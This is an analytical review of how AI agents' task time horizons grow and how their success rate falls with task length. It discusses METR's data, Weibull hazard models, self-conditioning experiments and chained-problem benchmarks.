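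Faster progress in pretraining cannot explain the first speed-up, because horizons were already growing faster in 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly. Better pretraining could have contributed to the growth of 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither of two broad capability indexes, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, shows a matching break in trend. They should have shown one under the version of emergent competence that equates general ability with pretraining loss. The examples of GPT-4o and o3 also suggest that this version is wrong. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, so it may not reflect whatever that stage contributes to step reliability.

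The break may also have more to do with OpenAI than with AI in general. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the accumulated research all at once in a model that appeared around March 2026. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling before then.

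AI systems that do AI research may also have made the trend steeper. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities advanced about twice as fast after October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. Faster research could improve single steps, long-task skills or both, so this explanation doesn't favour either hypothesis.

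### Whether long-task skills run out

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, holds a third position, that long tasks need skills of their own but only a limited number of them. An agent that can manage a one-day project may have a lot to learn before it can manage a two-day one, while an agent that can manage a one-year project probably has little left to learn before it can manage a two-year one. Each doubling of the time horizon then requires fewer new skills than the last, so if developers supply skills at a steady rate, the horizon's growth accelerates.

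Each missing skill an agent learns could lengthen its time horizon by a larger factor than the one before. For example, if an agent has a 0.0001 chance of failing at each step through ordinary slips, plus 0.001 for each of ten long-task skills it lacks, its horizon is 69 steps. Learning five of the skills roughly doubles this to 136, and learning two or three more doubles it again. Learning the last skill makes the horizon eleven times as long.

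But the ten gaps need not be long-task skills, since fixing ten kinds of single-step mistake one at a time would produce the same curve. Accelerating growth would therefore support the AI Futures Project's account only if reliability on single steps stayed roughly constant. The calculation also holds only if the last skill is as easy to teach as the first. If the remaining skills take months of work to practise, each may take longer to teach than the last, which could cancel the acceleration.

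The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized the group's 2025 curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon took about 10% less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches an infinite horizon on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together take another 36 months, however short the horizon was at the start. Titotal objected that the forecast therefore hardly depends on how capable today's models are, and that the curve fitted METR's historical data poorly. The group conceded some of the criticisms and revised its model, but replied that growth must eventually be faster than exponential, because an AI that matches human experts on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon.

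That reply supports a bend at some point, but not at any particular length, and certainly not the 10%. It also overstates what an AI would need to do to match people. People fail at long projects too, so an AI exactly as reliable as they are could still have a finite 50% horizon.

The record so far gives the idea limited support. METR found that an exponential fitted horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date. The data in that comparison ended just as the faster growth was becoming visible. In August 2025 a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* put the figure at four hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.5, the longest-horizon model of that year in the table, had a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours. If its 80% horizon was four to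 six times shorter, as with earlier models, it was about an hour. Growth did become faster than the original trend, but by much less than that curve required, and the latest doubling time of 3.6 months gives no sign that each doubling is now quicker than the last.

### A slowdown that has not appeared

The simplest prediction of the separate-skills hypothesis is that growth stalls at the task length where a new skill becomes necessary. The time horizon has grown nearly 700-fold, from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to a working week, and the trend shows no stall. Fithian's analysis is also evidence against this prediction. If tasks longer than, say, four hours required a skill that models lacked, difficulty should jump at four hours, but beyond 30 minutes it rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take. However, the method would miss some thresholds because it fits one smooth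 curve to all 26 AIs, which would blur a sudden jump and could hide an obstacle that early models faced and later ones overcame.

This growth counts strongly against a fixed barrier somewhere below a week. It is weaker evidence against the view that long tasks need separate skills that developers can teach, since developers had strong reasons to build longer training tasks during those years. A barrier at a month or more also remains possible, because nobody has measured horizons that long.

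The emergent-competence hypothesis fits the smooth trend better, but METR's chart plots time horizons against release dates, so it cannot show whether horizons lengthened in proportion as errors on single steps became rarer.

### Other domains and weaker judgment

METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but at different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Such differences pose a problem for the version of the separate-skills hypothesis in which the missing skills are general, such as keeping track of a plan or dividing up effort. A model that had learned general skills in software should carry them into other fields and have roughly similar horizons wherever it found the single steps equally easy. Large differences between fields suggest either that the steps are not equally easy or that long-task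 skills are tied to particular kinds of work. Measuring the model's reliability at single steps in each field would distinguish these two explanations.

Models may do especially well on software tasks with automatic scoring. METR found that success drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running a program to check it. No model produced anything METR could use on the November update's evaluation-design task, but Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". METR has few such tasks, so it is hard to say how fast models' judgment is improving.

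Feedback on a bug fix arrives in seconds, while feedback on a choice of research direction may take months, so weak judgment is easy to mistake for difficulty with long tasks. Models are also poor at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that missing feedback matters even when a task is short. To show that length matters as well, researchers would have to compare long and short tasks with equally quick and clear feedback.

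Results from ordinary work raise the same difficulty. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% time horizons on the companies' own work. Faisal puts these at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart predicts.

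A gap that large could have causes other than agents being bad at long work. Naam compares the internal figures with horizons inferred from a general capability score, which adds an uncertain conversion, and acknowledges the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If an agent has a two-hour horizon at 50% success and its success falls with length as in the logistic curve with β = 1, its 80% horizon is half an hour. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, the agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon shrinks to seven and a half minutes. Unclear instructions or missing permissions could make short tasks impossible as easily as long ones.

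### Training on the tasks in the test

Both *AI 2027*'s critics and METR's admirers rely on a task suite that may resemble what developers train on. *How to game the METR plot* argues that cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning exercises dominated the range of task lengths that mattered most for models at the time, and that OpenAI had openly targeted these abilities in its Codex coding models. Only 14 tasks fell in that range, so one or two more successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. The essay objects that METR happens to measure what developers care about most and that the trend may not carry over to other work, but it does not accuse developers of training to improve their place on the chart.

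The larger suite of 228 tasks reduces the small-sample problem, but by less than it would if the tasks were independent. Fithian notes that they belong to 79 families, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others. Adding tasks also does not address the concern that the tasks resemble what the models were trained on.

If the objection is right, the trend gives much less support to emergent competence. Long horizons in cybersecurity and machine learning would reflect practice on long tasks in those fields, which agents need if the separate-skills hypothesis is true. Developers could test this by reporting the lengths of their training tasks alongside each model's horizon. If horizons kept growing well past the longest tasks in training, practice on tasks of that length could not explain the growth. If horizons rose only when the training tasks got longer, the smooth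 line on METR's chart would mostly reflect how quickly developers had built longer tasks.

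## How success falls as tasks get longer

A time horizon is only one point on the curve of success rate against task length. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can lose reliability at different rates on either side of it. The curve should have a different shape if errors accumulate at a steady rate than if agents lack a skill that only long tasks require.

Statisticians who study how long patients survive or machines run describe such curves by the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of length given no failure so far. For AI agents, the unit is a minute or an hour of the time a human would need for the task, regardless of how fast the agent works.

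### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard rate is the same all the way through a task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive sample, and its 50% time horizon T is a half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Doubling the time a task takes a person squares an agent's chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, and 19 is well within that estimate's margin of error.

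This is the p^n formula with minutes in place of steps, and it is consistent with the emergent-competence hypothesis. If every minute of work contains about the same number of equally risky steps, and σ_j is 1, the hazard is constant. An agent that reaches the fifth hour of a task is then no more likely to fail during that hour than during the first, and its chance of completing an hour's work is the same whether the hour is counted as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. Ord also took the good fit as indirect evidence that failing one subtask usually means failing the whole task, which would mean that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

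People did not fit the pattern. Those whom METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant hazard they would have succeeded 0.4% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6%, which is the figure for six hours.)

### A hazard that falls with length

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton published a reanalysis of METR's data that used the Weibull distribution, the next simplest curve in survival analysis. It adds a shape parameter, κ:

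S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

With κ = 1, this is the constant-hazard curve. The hazard rises with length if κ is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls with length if κ is below 1. At κ = 0.6, for example, each doubling of length lowers the hazard by about 24%.

Hamilton's estimates of κ were significantly below 1 for every model. Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard because of these estimates, in a February 2026 post titled *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord describes the models' values as clustered around 0.6, while Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives Hamilton's range for leading models as 0.6 to 0.9. The value for humans was 0.37.

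The table shows what these values imply for agents or people with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Success if κ = 1 | Success if κ = 0.6 | Success if κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

If a person and an agent both have a two-hour horizon but the person has a lower κ, the person will finish more of the eight-hour tasks and fewer of the half-hour ones, so a lower κ is not always better.

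The ratio of an agent's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon gives a quick check on these estimates. METR found ratios of four to six, which correspond to a κ between 0.63 and 0.82. The human κ would give a ratio of 21.

The value of κ has hardly changed in newer models. According to Ord, they improved through the Weibull curve's other parameter, λ. This change in λ lowers the hazard by the same factor at every task length and appears as a longer T in the formula above. It lengthens the 50% and 80% horizons by the same factor, and METR had found that the two grew at almost the same pace.

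### What a falling hazard would mean

Suppose agents lack a skill that is useless in the first hour of a task but vital after the fourth, such as remembering why they made an early decision. They would do well on short tasks, but their failure rate (the hazard) would rise once tasks passed four hours, and κ would be above 1. Taken at face value, the fitted curves are evidence against skills that become necessary only late in a task.

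These results count less against skills that matter from the start. An agent that is bad at choosing a plan will often go wrong early, and the runs that continue will mostly be those in which it happened to choose well. Its hazard would then fall even though it lacked planning skill. METR's tasks are also poorly suited to detecting skills that start to matter late in a task. Kwa and colleagues designed them as self-contained units of work, which usually need much less context than a typical task in the middle of a larger project.

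The simplest form of emergent competence also fits the data poorly. If σ_j is 1 and steps are alike, κ should be 1. With κ at 0.6, agents do better on long tasks than they would if errors simply compounded, as if σ_j were above 1.

The comparison with people favours the separate-skills hypothesis. Models became much more capable over the period covered, and their overall hazard fell steeply, but κ did not move towards the human value. Some movement would be natural under the flexible version of emergent competence. Ord suggested in 2025 that people might be better than models at correcting subtasks they had failed earlier. If so, general improvement may not have given models the ability to recover from errors.

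The result for Claude Opus 4.5 raises doubts about how well anyone can measure κ. The model had an excellent 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon, which a low κ would explain, so Ord was quite sure that its κ would be closer to the human one. Instead, the fit gave it a κ like other agents' and a λ like that of humans. Ord was puzzled and suspected noise, since there is little data on any single model. If the estimates are that noisy, they could also miss a gradual change in κ across model generations.

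### Mixing easy and hard tasks

The success rates at one hour and at four hours come from different tasks, and the four-hour tasks are not extended versions of the one-hour ones. The curve therefore doesn't follow an agent through a single task, though both interpretations treat it as if it did. Kwa and colleagues borrowed the approach from item response theory, a statistical method for analyzing exam questions, and use the time a task takes humans as a proxy for its difficulty.

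A mixture of easy and hard tasks can by itself produce a falling hazard, the rate at which surviving runs fail. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but the agent's half-life is 1 hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with the same mix at every task length. The agent will succeed on 73% of one-hour tasks and 58% of two-hour tasks. Read as a survival curve, these results imply that 27% of runs fail in the first hour and 20% of the survivors fail in the second. By the fifth hour, the figure is 7%. It falls even though the agent becomes no more reliable during any given task, because runs on hard tasks tend to fail sooner. Their share of the surviving runs drops from half at the start to about 7% after four hours.

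The size of the effect is also realistic. A Weibull curve through this agent's success rates at one and four hours has a κ of about 0.66, well inside the range for leading models.

Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, before anyone had fitted κ. Zhao has since proved a general version. In a standard model in which tasks differ in difficulty, a Weibull curve with a given κ can come from tasks whose individual hazards have that κ or any higher one. So a fitted κ of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, varied the difficulty across tasks, and got a fitted κ of 0.53.

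METR's tasks clearly vary in this way. GPT-5's split between tasks it always solved and tasks it always failed is one sign. Fithian looked at every set of repeated runs by one AI on one task and found that in 83% of the sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If task length alone determined the chance of success, the figure would be about 60%.

So a κ below 1 is roughly what we should expect from a varied set of tasks, whichever hypothesis is true. By the likelihood rule, it is weak evidence for either.

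### Repeated runs of the same task

Zhao avoided this problem by using METR's repeated runs. Under a constant hazard, doing a one-hour task twice carries the same risk as doing a two-hour task once. The chance of succeeding in both of two attempts at the same one-hour task should therefore equal the success rate on two-hour tasks, even if some tasks are much harder than others. In the example above, both are 58%.

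If the hazard (the chance of failing at a given moment, given no failure so far) falls during a task, an agent is less likely to fail in the second hour of a long task than in the first hour of a new one. It should therefore complete a two-hour task more often than it succeeds in both of two attempts at a one-hour task. If the hazard rises, the reverse should hold.

Zhao's results lean towards a rising hazard. In METR's older data, GPT-5 was about as likely to succeed twice at a given length as to succeed once on tasks 1.2 times as long (interval 1.09 to 1.45). If the hazard were constant, the ratio would be 2. The other four leading models in those data gave similar results. Zhao used pairs of runs that METR had launched at different times, because runs launched together might have the same outcome only because they shared a technical fault.

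The newer data are less clear. Only five leading models had enough runs from different batches, and three of them showed a rising hazard. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models clearly showed a rising hazard. But no analysis that Zhao counts as formal evidence clearly showed a falling hazard in any model.

These results depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with METR's data. Runs of the same task must be independent, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must not change with length. Interpreting the results as a hazard within tasks also requires assuming that a long task behaves like a shorter one continued. Zhao points out that without this assumption, the same numbers could mean that difficulty grows faster than the time humans need. A four-hour task might have harder steps than a one-hour task, as well as more steps.

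Even a real rise in the hazard may not involve a long-task skill. Suppose an agent never slips on steps it can do, but some tasks contain a single step it cannot do, and longer tasks are more likely to contain one. In each of those tasks, the hazard is zero until the agent reaches that step, and then failure is certain. Zhao's test would show a rising hazard, even though the agent would also fail that step if given it alone. This explanation falls under the emergent competence hypothesis, and it fits GPT-5's results well, since on many tasks its attempts either all succeeded or all failed. Self-conditioning would also make the hazard rise, because earlier errors would make later ones more likely. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing agents on the same task at several lengths, but METR's suite does not include tasks in multiple lengths.

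### How much depends on the choice of curve

Ord reports that METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve in Hamilton's comparison. In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) left out one family of tasks at a time and tested how well different curves predicted the missing results. The Weibull and the ordinary logistic curve did about equally well.

The two curves can imply different hazards, however. A Weibull hazard with κ below 1 falls from the start, while a logistic hazard with slope β above 1 rises and then falls. Zhao found slopes above 1 for 15 of 32 models in METR's older data, including o3 and GPT-5. For GPT-5, the fitted logistic hazard rises up to a task length of about 17 minutes and then falls. The finding that the hazard falls throughout for every model therefore comes partly from choosing the Weibull curve, whose hazard can't rise and then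 fall.

In METR's test, a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models gave the best predictions. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more noise than information. This agrees with Ord's observation that κ has barely changed. But METR would also have gotten this result if the slopes did differ and 230 tasks were too few to measure the differences.

A few failures on trivial tasks can also flatten a fitted curve. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved. In a Weibull fit, such failures also lower κ, though they may have little to do with how agents handle length.

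Errors in the human times also flatten the curve by putting hard tasks among the short ones and easy tasks among the long ones. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, or a factor of four where researchers had to estimate the time themselves. Fithian counts 29% of tasks as lacking usable timings.

Fithian's October 2026 analysis allows for a more complicated relation between human time and difficulty. It estimates a hidden difficulty for each task based on which AIs solve it, and relates that difficulty to human time with a spline, a flexible curve. This model predicted held-out tasks better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. It also produced the flat stretch in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes.

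For a model of GPT-4's generation, with a horizon of a few minutes, success therefore falls very little as tasks lengthen from 5 to 30 minutes. A Weibull curve can only represent this as a sharply falling hazard, even though the reason is that the 30-minute tasks are not much harder than the 5-minute ones. This may also affect comparisons between generations, because if the flat stretch pulled κ down for older models, a real decline in κ among newer ones could look like no change.

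Another item-response analysis, *BRIDGE* (2026), fitted a straight line to difficulty against the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks, and the line explained 81% of the variance. The two results are compatible because a straight line can fit well overall and still be wrong in the flat stretch, which covers only about a quarter of the suite's range, counted in doublings of human time. Neither analysis shows what happens beyond 30 hours, and Fithian warns that the relation could become flat or steep again.

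The curves differ most on very short tasks, where agents almost always succeed. According to Ord, the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic estimate. This disagreement is a problem here because the short end of the curve is the closest METR's data come to measuring step reliability. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair. Its whole suite has fewer than 300 tasks.

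### The human baseline

The gap between κ = 0.6 and κ = 0.37 is the best argument in these data for a missing ability, but it depends on the results of people working for METR under artificial conditions. Failures that have little to do with the task, such as failures from boredom, can occur at any task length, and they lower κ.

If a person had a constant hazard and a half-life of four hours, but also gave up on 30% of tasks of every length, they would succeed on 67% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through those two points has a κ of about 0.35, slightly below the human estimate, even though this person has no special ability to recover from errors.

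Giving up cannot be the whole explanation, because this imaginary person would complete only 9% of 12-hour tasks and METR's workers completed more than 20%. Differences between people could explain the rest. An agent's curve describes one model, but the human curve combines many workers. Ord pointed out that the success rate of a mixed group falls more slowly than it would under a constant hazard, even if every worker has a constant hazard, for the same reason that it does with a mixture of tasks. At 12 hours, most of the successes would come from the best workers.

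Counting failed human attempts as evidence about a task's length has less effect on κ. ErnestScribbler found that doing so raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, which mostly shifts the curve along the time axis without changing its shape. A fair comparison of shapes would need a separate curve for each person, with enough tasks to fit it, and a record of why each failed attempt ended. Without those, a κ of 0.37 could fit the people METR hired as a group but very few of them individually.

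## Experiments that lengthen a task without making its steps harder

METR's eight-hour tasks differ from its one-hour tasks in much more than length. To isolate the effect of length, some researchers use artificial tasks that repeat one easy step any number of times. If a model does the step almost perfectly but fails the long version, the failure can't be due to a lack of knowledge or the need for a cleverer idea.

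### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, first released in September 2025, contains the fullest experiment of this kind. The model receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word and must look up the number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. The dictionary contains all the knowledge the task needs and the words serve as the plan, so the model only has to handle execution, which means carrying out steps that someone else has chosen.

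The researchers tested several sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma3, two families of open models, and at first did not let them reason before answering. All the models except the smallest, which had 4 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and this benefit did not appear to shrink as size increased, even though the task does not require the extra knowledge that larger models have.

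The first turn is a poor measure of p because the total starts at zero, so the model only has to repeat the number it looked up. From the second turn on, it also has to add. A near-perfect first turn therefore doesn't rule out an error rate of about 4.5% per turn, which is the rate at which independent errors would reduce accuracy to 50% by turn 15. When the researchers tested the parts separately, models stayed nearly perfect at lookup alone and at adding two numbers alone. Their accuracy declined slowly over many turns when they added given numbers to a running total, and it declined faster on the full task. A fair estimate of p would require testing the whole step in isolation, starting from a nonzero total such as 347.

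### Planting mistakes in the history

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The cause was either the growing text or the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the models' past answers with invented ones, controlled what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if it correctly updated the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so only new mistakes lowered a model's score.

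With an error-free history, models still did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, which the researchers attribute to the length of the text. Larger models lost less accuracy, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect. Errors in the history lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more. Larger models were no less prone to this effect, called self-conditioning. The researchers suggest that it comes from learning to predict likely text, since a history full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

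The result shows that p, the chance of getting a step right, depends on what happened at earlier steps and so is not constant, even when all the steps are of the same kind.

However, self-conditioning does not explain why Qwen3-32B fails so early, because a single mistake ends the run in that measurement and self-conditioning can only begin after a mistake. Nor does it affect σ_j, which concerns only runs that are correct so far. The test with an error-free history comes closest to measuring p·σ_100, and the largest models scored nearly 1 on it. This favours emergent competence, since the loss from length faded as models grew. But a score of nearly 1 can still mean that many long runs fail, since a model that gets 99.5% of turns right has only a 61% chance of completing 100 turns without a mistake.

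Self-conditioning matters more in work where mistakes can be repaired, because one repairable mistake can lead to several. The researchers also found failures resembling it in realistic agent runs.

### Reasoning before answering

With reasoning enabled, the Qwen3 models no longer showed self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every answer in the history was wrong.

The paper gives two possible reasons why the models don't self-condition when reasoning is on. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or they may have seen less of their earlier output, because the software deleted their reasoning from previous turns. The first explanation can't be complete. Most of these Qwen3 models are the same network with reasoning switched on or off, and they still self-condition with it off, so any benefit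 from the training depends on reasoning being on.

Several simpler remedies were less effective. Asking Gemma3 models to work step by step, without reasoning training, did not stop self-conditioning. Asking them to recheck the old total helped at first, but the extra text soon filled their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly gained from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors when they did it. Taking a majority vote among many quick answers helped only slightly. Deleting all but the most recent turns did clearly help a model without reasoning.

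That last result suggests that a model can avoid copying its mistakes by not looking at them. The reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have started over and added up all the words, which were still in the conversation. This is uncertain because the scoring rule, taken literally, marks a fresh, correct total as wrong whenever the previous one was wrong. An agent four days into a software project can't escape its mistakes by redoing everything, because by then the mistakes are part of the software.

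Reasoning also lets models do far more in one turn. The researchers looked for the longest list of words each model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 2,000. These models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. A network could in theory add a list of numbers in parallel, so the researchers also tested models on multiplying chains of small matrices, which is harder to shortcut. Models without reasoning could not manage even two, and reasoning again helped greatly.

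### Where reasoning is not enough

Reasoning protects models less well when the mistake in their context is a failed attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check those solutions first. On ten hard problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B fell from 65% to 41% with one wrong solution and to 30% with two. GPT-5 fell only from 89% to 86%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 99% to 95%. Telling the weaker models that the solution was wrong did not restore their scores. On an arithmetic puzzle that let the researchers compare answers, the new attempts were similar in structure to the failed ones.

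An agent whose first bug fix has failed is in much the same position. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lose little, which suggests that the problem mostly goes away as models get stronger. That would favour emergent competence, but their developers may also have trained them on contexts full of failed attempts. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) report in *Pigeonholing* that such training works. They planted errors in the conversations used to train small open models with reinforcement learning, and these models then did 43% to 60% better in bad contexts than models given ordinary reinforcement learning. So, at least in small models, ordinary reinforcement learning on clean problems leaves much of this ability untaught.

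Deleting old reasoning may have helped Qwen3, but it can also ruin a model's performance. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute a cryptographic hash through 196 dependent tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers exactly from call to call. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a hash got it right. Another 71 produced none, although the researchers had aborted some of those during development. When the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning, the success rate collapsed. When the same text was moved into the model's visible replies, runs still usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls.

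The results may differ because the models used their reasoning for different things. Qwen3 could recover the total from the words in the conversation, whereas gpt-oss-120b seems to have relied on its notes to keep its place. Some of gpt-oss-120b's failures were also not random. Seven of its long runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation, 40 to 47, and none of its successful runs did.

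### Errors in runs that are still correct

In other experiments, reasoning models became less reliable as tasks got longer, even without planted mistakes. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models on tasks such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. An answer counted only if every position was right. On all 19 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell faster with length than it would with a constant error rate per position. The length at which half the answers failed ranged from 7 to 344 positions.

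The curve that fitted best in 14 of the 19 cases has the same form as the Weibull curve, and it falls steeply enough that κ must be above 1. METR's data gave a κ below 1, but mixing easy and hard tasks lowers κ, and the tasks at each length in these experiments are nearly alike.

Hou and colleagues also split one of the jobs, multiplying strings of symbols, into pieces and joined the results. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's halfway length from about 80 positions to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. If p were constant, splitting would have made no difference, since the model would still need the same number of correct steps. The improvement is therefore evidence that σ_j is below 1 even in models with reasoning training.

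It is less clear that a skill is missing, because replacing letters one by one requires no memory of earlier letters and no plan. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant parts of its context, add up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong output. Their two-parameter formula closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on a variety of repetitive tasks, with some exceptions. If they are right, developers need to reduce these small errors, which practice on long projects might or might not do. The error rate also does not always rise. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that some models' errors in carrying digits during long additions fit independent coin flips with a fixed probability.

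A step can also get harder without anyone changing the instructions. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 short records with reasoning off. For each record, the model had to write its number, add two integers and flag any code it had seen before. It never miscounted in 8,000 steps, and its additions stayed roughly as accurate throughout. But its errors in spotting repeated codes became about six times as frequent after step 200. These errors also became more frequent in runs with no earlier mistakes, though that comparison is based on very few errors.

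The model still recognised codes from 5 or 40 steps back as well as before. Most of its late errors were missing repeats of codes from 150 or more steps earlier, or flagging new codes as repeats, which became common once it had seen many codes. Checking a code against 350 others is harder than checking it against 50. After step 173, the error rate was 8 times lower in the 14-billion-parameter model and 28 times lower in the 32-billion one, so general improvement greatly reduced late errors without any training on long lists.

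Serval also planted an error by raising the model's count by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning because the model carried the old error forward without making new ones. A reminder of the true count before every message corrected the count within two steps.

### Chains of harder problems

Most real steps are harder than a lookup. *R-HORIZON* (2025) tested 25 reasoning models on chains of ordinary benchmark problems. In the mathematical chains, each problem after the first is missing a number that depends on the previous answer, and the model has to solve the whole chain in a single reply. The researchers compared each model's success rate on the chains with the product of its success rates on the separate problems, which is the rate expected if σ_j is 1.

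The table shows a rough version of this comparison for chains of five AIME problems, using each model's average score on single problems. The last column is the average of σ_j over the second through fifth problems.

| Model and problem set | One problem | Five, if σ_j = 1 | Five, observed | Average σ_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% | 0.81 |
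| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% | 0.99 |

DeepSeek-R1 completed about half as many five-problem chains as its single-problem score implies. Qwen3-235B completed almost as many as expected with the 2024 problems but fewer than half as many as expected with the 2025 ones. Chains had five problems in both years, so the number of problems can't be the whole cause. The 2025 problems may need longer solutions, or a few awkward ones may recur in many chains, since each year's competition has only 30 problems.

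The types of errors are also evidence about the cause. Models rarely made mistakes in passing a number from one problem to the next. Most of their mistakes were within problems, and they often stopped before reaching the end. They used too much of their reasoning on the early problems, and in more than half of cases they never looked back beyond the current problem. Poor division of effort fits the separate-skills hypothesis, and *R-HORIZON* reports that training on chains improved it.

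Much newer models still do worse on longer chains. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for working 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences, while Claude Fable 5.1's dropped sharply at around five stages. Astra's score fell least when it ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. These results are weaker evidence than the running-total experiment because scenes with more stages may also be harder at each stage.

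### Did reasoning training teach the missing skill?

Nobody designed Qwen3's reasoning training around running totals. If the training removed self-conditioning anyway, a general ability seems to have carried over to long tasks, as the emergent-competence hypothesis predicts. A defender of separate skills can reply, as with o3, that the models learned the long-task skill during reasoning training.

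Some evidence supports that reply. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on problems where their working contained at least one detected failure. On tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, the reasoning models reached the right answer two to three times as often as the ordinary ones. When the working contained no detected failure, both kinds were right 96% to 99% of the time. Much of the reasoning models' advantage on those tasks therefore came from recovering from failures. However, the ordinary models recovered slightly better on a logic test that relies more on pattern matching.

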